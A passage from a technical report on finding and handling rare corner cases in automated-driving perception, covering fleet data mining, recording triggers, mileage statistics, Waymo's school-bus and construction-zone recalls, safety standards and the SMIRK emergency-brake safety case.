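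Cao and colleagues won a second ranking, which measures only whether a system finds the right moments, with a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for chance. A system could reach this score by finding 77 per cent of the relevant moments and wrongly returning 23 per cent of the others. In a 1,000-hour archive containing six minutes of a certain situation, such a system would return 4.6 of those minutes along with 230 hours of irrelevant driving. People would still have a lot to review, or a second model would have to narrow down the results.

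Speed is another obstacle. The competition's recordings total 4.2 hours, which a single fleet can record in minutes. Davidson and colleagues consider their method too slow for real-world use. Chen and Greer speed it up by computing a compact description of every frame in advance. Software then compares each request with these descriptions and runs the detailed search only on the best-matching segments.

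Searching for rare objects in single images is difficult too. If 40 images show a wheelchair, for example, one of the SearchAD benchmark's measures is how many of the first 40 results contain one. Embacher and colleagues found that text requests worked better than example images and that training on the benchmark's labels helped considerably, but they still describe the overall results as "unsatisfactory". Many of the objects are tiny. In the category that includes balls, pallets and shopping trolleys, the median object is smaller than 28 by 28 pixels, which is less than 0.04 per cent of the area of a Cityscapes image. A description of the whole image may hardly reflect such an object.

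### Generating cases that nobody recorded

These searches can find only what a vehicle has already encountered. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes detecting cases in existing data from generating them. In a driving simulator, engineers can put a mattress in the lane, move it ten metres, turn off the street lights and repeat the test. The simulator also provides the correct label for every pixel, so nobody has to label the images.

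A corner case often consists of ordinary conditions in an unusual combination. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. Four conditions with five values each give 625 combinations. Engineers can cover every pair of values from different conditions with 25 tests, but they may then miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Bogdoll and colleagues propose machine-readable descriptions of corner cases from which a simulator could produce such variations. Language models can also turn a sentence into simulator settings, although Chen and Greer note that keeping the generated scenes physically plausible and under control remains hard.

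Learned world models, an alternative to hand-built simulators, are networks trained on driving video to predict how a scene continues. They can generate new video from a real starting point. Their images may look more natural than a simulator's, but mattresses on motorways are rare in the training recordings, so a model may generate an implausible mattress or one that slides along like a car. Unlike a simulator, a world model also does not automatically provide a correct label for every pixel.

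Generated images have already exposed weaknesses, as when the detectors in *ClimaOoD* did worse in artificial tunnels and at night. It is harder to establish whether they are good training material. A network can learn to recognise traces of the rendering instead of the object, much as the FCDD road-damage detector may have learned to tell two datasets apart. Engineers can check for this by training one network with generated images of mattresses and one without, then testing both on images of real mattresses. Because this test needs real images, generation reduces the need for recordings but does not remove it.

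### Does training on mined cases help with other cases?

Adding pictures of lost ladders to the training data should help a network recognise ladders. For safety, it matters more whether this also helps with objects missing from that data, such as a fallen surfboard.

Published results on mined driving data give little support for this so far. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a driving network on their rare situations, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22. The score ranges from 4 to 10 and measures how well the planned path agrees with paths that human experts rated highly. Using more cameras added another 0.08. The test scenes were similar in kind to the training scenes, so this small gain does not show that the network copes better with other kinds of scenes. The score also rates the planned path and does not directly measure perception.

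The experiments by Li and colleagues on ordinary photographs, described earlier, suggest that the benefit may extend only to similar objects. Training on sample outliers also made their network less accurate on altered images of familiar classes, which a test on mined cases alone would not reveal.

A convincing test of whether mined cases improve a network in general would leave one kind of case out of training. Engineers could train a network on mined boxes, tyres and furniture, and then test it on animals. They should compare it with a second network trained on the same number of additional images chosen at random, because more data of any kind may help. Until such tests show a general improvement, I think developers should assume only that mined cases close the particular gaps they came from.

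### When the car decides what to record

In practice, a fleet cannot keep all the data its vehicles generate. Chen and Greer note that a single vehicle can generate terabytes of data per hour. Uploading one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 22 hours. Embacher and colleagues consider large-scale collection from customers' cars infeasible without filters that recognise the desired objects and scenes. The car therefore has to select what to record, so offline detection depends on a trigger that operates under run-time conditions.

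A trigger that only saves data for later analysis can be slower and less precise than a monitor that controls the brakes. The car can keep the last 30 seconds in temporary memory and save them only when the trigger fires, so the trigger can fire several seconds after an event and still preserve the moments before it. It can therefore use evidence that comes too late for an alarm, such as hard braking, a swerve or a driver taking over. Because false triggers do little harm, engineers can also set a low threshold and adjust it to the amount of data they can handle.

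Many carmakers could reuse existing detectors to select corner cases in the car. Porsche says that it currently sends all recorded data to the cloud for analysis, but that its network is small enough that it could one day run in the car and upload only the corner cases.

If the recording trigger in the vehicle misses a case, the data are not saved and no offline search can find it. Suppose the trigger saves 60 per cent of the relevant cases and the offline search finds 95 per cent of those. Together they find only 57 per cent, and a better search could raise this to 60 per cent at most. The losses are also unlikely to be random. If the trigger uses the same anomaly score as the monitor in the car, it will miss the same objects, such as a grey crate on grey asphalt, and engineers who search the archive will conclude that such crates hardly ever occur.

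A driving system's internal signals are least dependable in the situations where they matter most. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a system that uses an internal risk estimate, called "fear", to decide when an expert should step in and guide the learning. According to the paper, this estimate may be wrong when perception is badly degraded, a sensor is faulty or the situation is highly atypical.

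Using a driver's reaction as the trigger for saving a recording depends less on the vehicle's own perception. If the driver steers around a crate that the perception system missed, the vehicle detects the swerve and saves the recording. This does not work in a driverless car, and a human driver does not swerve if the crate lies in the next lane.

### Running a new model silently

A second model can also trigger a recording. In silent or *shadow* operation, a new version of the software runs in the car on the same sensor data as the active version but does not control the vehicle. The car saves a recording whenever the two disagree, for example when the new version detects a pedestrian and the active one does not. The second driving system that Kaljavesi and colleagues tested in Munich worked similarly, but they intended its disagreement as a warning to the car.

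Silent operation exposes the new version to real traffic without putting anyone at risk, and engineers can use each disagreement to find where at least one version is probably wrong. It tests perception better than driving, because the recording shows only what happened with the active version in control. If the new version would have braked and the active one did not, engineers cannot tell from the recording how the car behind would have reacted or what the new version would have done next.

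Two versions of a network trained on mostly the same data are likely to fail in many of the same cases. If neither detects a crate, for example, their outputs match, so the car saves no data. Any set of triggers that rely on similar networks has the same problem.

One remedy is to save some recordings at random, whether or not a trigger fires. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 pieces of lost cargo in a year, 100 of which are of a kind that no trigger detects. If the cars also save a random 1 per cent of their driving, the archive will contain one of these 100 on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. One recording is very little for retraining, but if a reviewer or a slow model finds it, engineers can learn that the triggers miss this kind of cargo and write a new trigger for it.

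## How much of the rare tail can be covered before and between releases?

Test driving can show that a frequent failure is gone, but rarer failures need proportionally more miles, and a new software version puts part of the evidence in doubt. Statistical methods can also estimate how many kinds of event remain unrecorded. Hazards can persist even after they are recorded. Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company knew of both problems and had changed the software.

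### Miles without a failure

Suppose a failure happens on average once in $N$ miles, independently of earlier failures. The chance of driving $m$ miles without one is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^m \approx e^{-m/N}.$$

If this chance is 5 per cent, a clean drive would be a surprise, so a developer who gets one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure is rarer than once in $N$ miles. Solving $e^{-m/N} = 0.05$ for $m$ gives

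$$m = N \ln 20 \approx 3N.$$

To show that a car hits lost cargo less than once in a million miles, the developer needs three million miles without a hit. The same factor of three gave the earlier figure of 250 hours for showing that false alarms occur less than once in 83 hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the rule to traffic deaths. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one in 92 million. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as the average. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement from $3N$ to $4.7N$, or 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone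 cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

A large commercial fleet shortens the time needed. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the NHTSA notice that opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The table combines that pace with the 2015 US rates that RAND gave in testimony.

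| Event to show as rarer than | Clean miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| The human injury rate (78 per 100 million miles) | 3.8 million | 2 weeks |
| The human death rate (1.12 per 100 million miles) | 267 million | 2.6 years |
| A tenth of the human death rate | 2.7 billion | 26 years |

No fleet operating among human drivers will go long without an injury, so the first row mainly shows how quickly a large fleet can measure common events. Evidence about deaths arrives only after the public has shared the road with the system for years.

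The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Miles driven in Phoenix provide little evidence about driving in Denver snow, and a developer will release many versions of the software over 2.6 years. Strictly speaking, the mileage count restarts at zero with each version. In practice most of the behaviour carries over, but nobody knows in advance which behaviour will change.

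### How much has nobody recorded?

Developers can estimate the share of unseen kinds of event from the ones they have seen only once. Suppose reviewers have accepted 1,000 recorded corner cases and sorted them into types, and that 120 of the types occur exactly once. With $f_1$ as the number of such types and $n$ as the number of events, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event is of a new type is

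$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{120}{1000} = 12\%.$$

To see why, we can remove one of the 1,000 events at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type is missing from the other 999 only if it was the only example of that type, which is true of 120 of the 1,000.

If the fleet meets one such event every 10,000 miles, and 12 per cent of those events are of a new type, it meets a new type about every 83,000 miles. At two million miles a week, it meets about 24 new types a week. The 12 per cent is not a failure rate, because some new types will be harmless and the car may handle others correctly without training.

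The estimate depends on how people define the types. If reviewers file a ladder, a plank and a surfboard under "lost cargo", three types that each occur once become one type that occurs three times, and the estimate falls although the data have not changed. For perception, the types would have to be narrow enough that a network that recognises one example is likely to recognise the others. The events also have to be independent, and seven robotaxis that enter the same closed lane in one night are closer to one event than to seven. The estimate covers only events that the recording triggers catch.

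In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask when a collection of scenario types is complete. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many packets someone must buy to get every picture in a series. If 20 rare types each make up one event in 10,000, then by the rule above a developer needs about 30,000 events for a 95 per cent chance of recording one particular type, and about 60,000 for the same chance of recording all 20.

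Unlike a count of miles, this gives developers a reasoned basis for deciding when to stop collecting. But they must assume how rare the rarest relevant type is, because they cannot estimate the frequency of a type that has never occurred in their data. If the rarest type makes up one event in a million, 60,000 events have only a 6 per cent chance of including it.

### Why fixing cases one by one may help little

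How fast the unseen share shrinks depends on the shape of the tail. The next table compares three hypothetical cases, each with 120 types seen exactly once in the first 1,000 events. In the first case, about 390 equally common rare types make up a fifth of all events. In the other two, the frequency of the $r$-th most common type is proportional to $1/r^a$ far out in the tail, so the unseen share shrinks roughly as $n^{-(1-1/a)}$, where $n$ is the number of events.

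| Recorded events | Equally common rare types | Heavy tail, $a = 2$ | Heavier tail, $a = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 1.2% | 4.8% |

If all types of event are equally common, collecting ten times as much data leaves almost no events of an unrecorded type, but with the heaviest tail, almost one event in twenty is still of an unrecorded type after a hundred times as much data. A developer with only the first 1,000 events could easily mistake one distribution for another.

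Many developers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent this routine from ever making a car acceptably safe. A made-up comparison shows why. In both columns, the car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and engineers perfectly fix every type of surprise that occurs in the first 100 million miles.

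| | Short tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of dangerous surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Types met in 100 million miles | About 63 | About 100 |
| Danger left after fixing them all | 37% | 99.9% |

If rare events follow a heavy-tailed distribution, engineers do more work but make the car hardly any safer. Koopman concludes that a vehicle must cope with novelty and detect when it encounters something unexpected, which is the argument for run-time detection.

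### Generalisation, simulation and large fleets

Koopman's argument is weaker if one fix covers many types. Suppose each fix in the heavy-tailed column also covers 999 related types, because a network trained on one ladder in the road also recognises planks, poles and rolled carpets. The 100,000 types then behave like 100 groups, and the danger left after 100 million miles drops to 37 per cent, as in the short tail. If each fix also covers only nine related types, 99 per cent of the danger remains.

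The dispute therefore depends on how well a fix for one case carries over to others, which nobody has measured well for street scenes. Learned systems clearly generalise to some extent, since they can recognise pedestrians even though no two images of them are identical. But the earlier results on mined driving data and on photographs give little evidence that they generalise to other kinds of case. The tail can also be heavier for one part of the system than for another. A planner may need only the information that a solid object half a metre high is in the lane, so a thousand kinds of cargo would be a single case for the planner, while a camera network that works with named classes may treat them as a thousand separate cases.

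Simulation helps most once somebody has identified a case, because developers can then count encounters instead of miles. Suppose a car comes upon a closed lane once in a million miles, and the developer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that it enters a closed lane less than once in a billion miles. On the road, that takes three billion miles without the car entering a closed lane. In simulation, the developer can run 3,000 different closures. If the car enters none of them, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that it enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters. Since it encounters one every million miles, that is less than one entry per billion miles.

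The saving is a factor of a million, but it depends on the simulated closures varying as real ones do and the simulated images affecting the network as real ones would. If either assumption is wrong, the result is worthless however many runs there are. Simulation also provides no information about types that no one has thought of, so it leaves the Good-Turing estimate unchanged.

Large fleets encounter rare events sooner. An event that occurs once in ten million miles would turn up about every five months in the fleet of 100 test cars above, and about every five weeks in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Every car can then receive the correction. But because all the cars run the same software, a fault in an update reaches the whole fleet just as quickly.

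### What driverless mileage shows so far

NHTSA reports that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, the total would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, and more if the pace rose as the fleet grew. That is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example. At the average death rate for American drivers, between two and three deaths would be expected over that distance, too few for a firm comparison between the system and human drivers.

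The data on less severe crashes are much better. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with human benchmarks and publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes it believes its cars avoided. The last two columns show how many crashes the benchmark predicts and how many occurred, as implied by these two figures.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Predicted | Occurred |
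|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 | 94 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 | 44 | 8 |

Chance alone cannot explain the gap between the 58 serious crashes predicted and the three that occurred, even though three is a small number. The true average for the same driving could be as high as 7.8 at 95 per cent confidence, so the reduction is still at least 86 per cent.

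The benchmark is the larger source of doubt. Waymo makes the comparison itself, and the result depends on whether the human drivers in the benchmark used similar streets at similar times and whether their crashes were recorded as reliably as Waymo's. The figures also pool many software versions, so a dangerous new release could go unnoticed in the average for some time.

The main limit of crash counts for corner cases is that they include only failures that end in a crash. Waymo's recall reports and public statements mention no collision connected to the school buses or the construction zones, so these failures would not appear in the table. Waymo's cars can crash far less often than human drivers and still repeatedly mishandle a particular situation.

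### School buses: a fault that arrived with an update

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Waymo gave its account in a recall report submitted to NHTSA on 10 December 2025, which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software already had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car correctly yielding to a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. According to Waymo, this behaviour first appeared with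 that release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September.

This episode supports both sides of the argument. The fleet exposed the fault within about a week of wide deployment, faster than any test fleet could have. But the more than 100 million miles driven earlier did not protect against it, because a change to one component made the car fail in a situation it used to handle. A developer who wants to rely on miles driven with earlier versions has to rerun the known cases on every new version, including cases that seem unrelated to the change.

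The recall report suggests that the fault lay in the software's decision-making rather than its perception, because the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus and so had evidently detected it. A novelty detector would probably not have flagged anything, since a yellow school bus in daylight is familiar. But the manufacturer wrote the report, and the field for the cause is empty.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars that gives priority to staying stopped for the school bus. On 5 December, the company said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from Texas authorities, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

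Road data could hardly have shown by 5 December whether the change had worked. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles at the fleet's pace. The fleet would have driven only about five million miles between 17 November and 5 December. Even with no related citations in that period, the $3N$ rule would have shown only that the rate was below one per 1.7 million miles, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Showing a tenfold reduction would have taken 36 million miles without a related citation, or 18 weeks. Waymo had validated the change before installing it, but the recall report does not give the results.

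The incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop.

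In this case the car asked for help while stopped in a safe place, as an uncertain system should, but the human gave the wrong answer. The car may have asked because it could not tell from its cameras whether the signals were active, or its software may request confirmation at every such bus. In either case, the November correction would not have helped, because it changed the car's priorities, and here the car was acting on false information. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent said no.

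In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The correction therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and up to a year passed afterwards. If 20 incidents happened before the correction and 30 after it, for example, most would have come after it even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. The actual number is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a report on the filing by Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

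Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. If true, this is stronger evidence than anything available in December. From April to early November, excluding ten weeks of summer holidays, the fleet would have driven at least 40 million miles, which would put the citation rate below one per 13 million miles. But a citation requires a witness or a camera on the bus, and an authority that issues tickets, so violations could be more common. The query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell how many began when a camera misread the bus's signals.

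### Construction zones: a known hazard that returned

Road works were no surprise either. NHTSA had listed driving into construction zones among Waymo incidents in a letter of May 2024. Two years later the company recalled 3,871 vehicles for doing so on freeways. In its report to NHTSA, the company describes two groups of events:

- In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned construction zones. The report states that the cars "did not recognize" the signs.
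- In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane and entered an area of active work. Here the report blames the wrong priority given to other freeway hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

The Phoenix events are the clearest evidence of a perception failure in either recall, although failing to "recognize" a sign could mean either that the cameras missed it or that the software read it without linking it to the ramp. Closure signs and traffic cones are familiar objects, so any difficulty more likely lay at the scene level, in interpreting their arrangement as a closed road ahead. The "and/or" in the Bay Area description leaves open whether perception failed there at all. The report does not break down the seven cars by cause or mention whether any monitor raised an alarm.

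The Phoenix events led Waymo to restrict freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures, and the Bay Area events followed within a month. Waymo's original NHTSA filing of 17 June only promised improvements. The amended filing of 2 July lists software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also added information about planned works and more remote assistance. The information about planned works does not depend on the cameras, which is sensible for closures that the authorities announce in advance, but it cannot help when a crew closes a lane at short notice. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

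On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions", noting that the new incidents came after corrective actions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

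The remedy may well have reduced the problem. Waymo's report lists events on three days within about five weeks in spring, while more than four months passed between the restart and the incidents the department cites. But the spring period was selected because it was unusually bad, and there are no public figures for the miles driven on freeways or the number of closures the cars met, so the quiet summer could be due to better software or to fewer closures on the cars' routes.

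Rarity does not explain these failures. In a Good-Turing count, construction zones would have been a familiar type since 2024 at the latest and would have added nothing to the unseen share, but particular arrangements of cones, signs and traffic within them remained unseen. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones before it reviews the ban. Counting encounters is a better way to provide this than counting miles. If the cars met 3,000 varied closures, some staged and some simulated, without entering a closed lane, that would show a failure rate below one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, a fleet that meets 100 closures a day would still have a car enter a closed lane every ten days.

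## What does each kind of detection add to a safety case, and what does it cost?

California wants evidence that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones before it reviews its ban on them using freeways. A *safety case* provides such evidence for a complete system, in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Offline detection mainly supports claims about situations that developers already know. Run-time detection can support claims about situations they don't know, but only if they can show that the detector works when the perception network fails. In a published safety case for an emergency braking system, an anomaly check prevented needless braking but also made the system miss more pedestrians.

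### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as a camera network failing to recognise a crate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process. Developers first test whether the system handles the known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the list. Finally, they estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet an undiscovered hazardous scenario. If this risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process.

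Offline search turns unknown scenarios into known ones. A run-time monitor changes the system and should reduce the harm from scenarios that stay unknown. SOTIF leaves it to developers to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

Two other documents cover AI and the safety case in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles from their training data to their use on the road. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and indicators that test the safety case's claims in service.

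The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries with different approval systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

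Regulation No. 185 enters into force only for parties to the underlying agreement that have neither objected nor declared that they will not apply it yet (United Nations, 2026). Guidance on both texts was still on the agenda of the forum's November 2026 session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426.

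| Document | In the moving vehicle | During development | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | A monitor is one possible way to reduce a risk | Tests of known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Observation of the released system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A monitor is one possible safety measure | Evidence about the AI component's data, training and tests | Continued checks on the component |
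| UL 4600 | The developer chooses the technology | A safety case for the whole vehicle | Indicators tied to the claims of the safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safe behaviour in normal, critical and failure situations; recording of safety data | Safety management, a safety case and credible tests | Monitoring and reports of serious occurrences |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Recognition of the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) | Documents, audits and tests before approval | Reports of safety-relevant occurrences |

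These documents mostly describe what manufacturers have to show and leave the method open. A manufacturer doesn't need an anomaly detector if its other evidence is convincing enough. If the safety case relies on one, the manufacturer has to show how much the detector reduces risk.

### How much credit a monitor earns

Suppose a car meets a corner case once per 10,000 km and its perception fails dangerously in 1 per cent of them. Without a monitor, that is one dangerous failure per million km. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of these failures and the car always responds safely, one failure per 10 million km remains. More generally, the number of uncontrolled failures per km is

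$$r = \lambda\,q\,(1 - c\,s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of corner cases per km, $q$ the share in which perception fails dangerously, $c$ the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and $s$ the share of caught failures to which the car responds safely and in time.

| Failures caught ($c$) | Safe responses ($s$) | Distance per uncontrolled failure |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 1 million km |
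| 50% | 100% | 2 million km |
| 90% | 100% | 10 million km |
| 99% | 100% | 100 million km |
| 90% | 80% | 3.6 million km |
| 99% | 80% | 4.8 million km |

If the vehicle fails to respond correctly to one detection in five, raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent makes little difference. The incident in which a Waymo detected floodwater but still drove into it would count as such a failure.

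False alarms can also reduce the monitor's safety benefit. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous failures and the car responds safely, it prevents 0.9 dangerous failures per million km. If it also raises a false alarm every 1,000 km, the car responds needlessly 1,000 times over the same distance. The monitor then makes the car safer only if fewer than about one in 1,100 of these responses causes comparable harm.

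### Where the evidence for the catch rate comes from

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches at least 90 per cent of dangerous failures, a developer needs to test it on 29 representative failures with no misses, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. If the monitor misses one, the developer needs 46 failures in total. To show a catch rate of at least 99 per cent, the developer needs 299 with no misses.

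If a car has one dangerous failure per million km, collecting 29 of them takes about 29 million km of driving. A developer could instead test the car and monitor together. By the zero-failure rule, about 30 million km without an uncontrolled failure would show that such failures happen less than once per 10 million km. Measuring the monitor separately therefore saves almost no test driving if all the evidence has to come from the road.

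Developers can save a lot if they get the failures some other way, for example by staging objects on a test track, simulating them or searching recordings. They can then test the run-time monitor on the archived cases in which the perception network failed. Offline detection thus provides the evidence needed to claim credit for the monitor in the safety case.

Developers must select these cases independently of the monitor, because an archive containing only failures that it flagged would make its catch rate look perfect. They also have to measure the catch rate again after retraining the perception network. A more reliable network produces fewer failures to test with. If it fails once in 10 million km instead of once in a million, collecting 29 natural failures takes 290 million km on average.

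### When the monitor and the network fail together

The catch rate must be measured on failures of the perception network. A detection rate measured on anomalies in general can be much higher because it includes all the objects that the network handles well. In this made-up example, a few corner cases are objects that blend into the road:

| | Objects that blend into the road | All other cases | Total |
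|---|---|---|---|
| Corner cases | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that the monitor flags | 40% | 96% | 94.9% |
| Dangerous perception failures | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Failures that the monitor catches | 320 | 192 | 512 |

The monitor flags 95 per cent of the corner cases but catches only 51 per cent of the failures. A developer who used the 95 per cent figure would expect one uncaught failure in about 20 million km, but the real rate would be one in 2 million km. The gap appears even though the example assumes that the monitor and the network make unrelated mistakes within each group. Its only cause is that the same kind of object is difficult for both.

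Developers can make a monitor less dependent on the perception network by using a second model for it. Hodge and colleagues call such detectors *wrappers*, and call detectors that are part of the network *filters*. A filter needs less computing power, but its performance depends on the network's. A wrapper can make its own predictions, though it may still share the network's camera, training images and labelling mistakes.

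In classical safety engineering, a monitor can check a redundant source of information against fixed rules. Dario and colleagues point out that this is hard for camera perception because there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for interpreting images. Other sensors help with some hazards. For example, lidar can detect a grey crate on grey asphalt by its shape.

Whatever the design, developers have to test the monitor and the network on the same cases and count how often both fail. A different architecture or supplier makes it more plausible that the two fail independently, but does not prove it. In the aircraft-landing experiment, the monitor that relied on the runway detector's outputs failed along with the detector in strong noise.

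### SMIRK: a safety case with an anomaly check

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians, to publish a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain (ODD) is a country road in clear daylight, with a 70 km/h speed limit, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK brakes only after several checks:

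1. The radar reports an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network checks whether the latest camera image shows a pedestrian.
3. An autoencoder tries to rebuild that part of the image. If the error is too large, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and rejects it.
4. Simple rules remove impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the remaining confidence is high enough, the car brakes with full force.

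The anomaly check can therefore only prevent braking, whereas most of the monitors above are meant to make the car more careful. Borg and colleagues chose this role after a hazard analysis. They rated a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than needless full braking, but noted that the driver can still brake for the pedestrian. They considered needless full braking almost uncontrollable. Drivers in NHTSA's phantom-braking inquiry could usually override the system, but their cars slowed only partly.

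With this design, an unknown object does not trigger the brakes. If a deer stands on the road, SMIRK should reject it, and the safety case assumes the car has a separate system for large animals. The anomaly check also cannot recover a pedestrian the network missed, because it runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian.

### How the developers tested it

The training and test images came from 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cubes and cones. Borg and colleagues split the images by the person or shape shown, so that the final verification set contained people and shapes absent from training. The people in that set were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the verification.

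The table shows the main requirements and the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements; 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

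The network alone produces too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the anomaly check. The check makes the system miss far more pedestrians, but the misses stay within the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all the requirements, but it does not meet the last one as originally written. That requirement is for 99 per cent of sequences to have no more than one miss, and with the anomaly check 2.3 per cent have more.

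### Who the anomaly check rejected

Within 80 metres, the anomaly check removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians. That is about nine added misses for every false detection removed, partly because 97 per cent of the test images show a pedestrian. The check removed false detections in about 5 per cent of the images without a pedestrian and added misses in 1.8 per cent of those with one. On a real road, where most objects that a radar reports are not pedestrians, it could remove more false detections for each miss it adds.

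The new misses were concentrated on one person:

| Figure in the verification data | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

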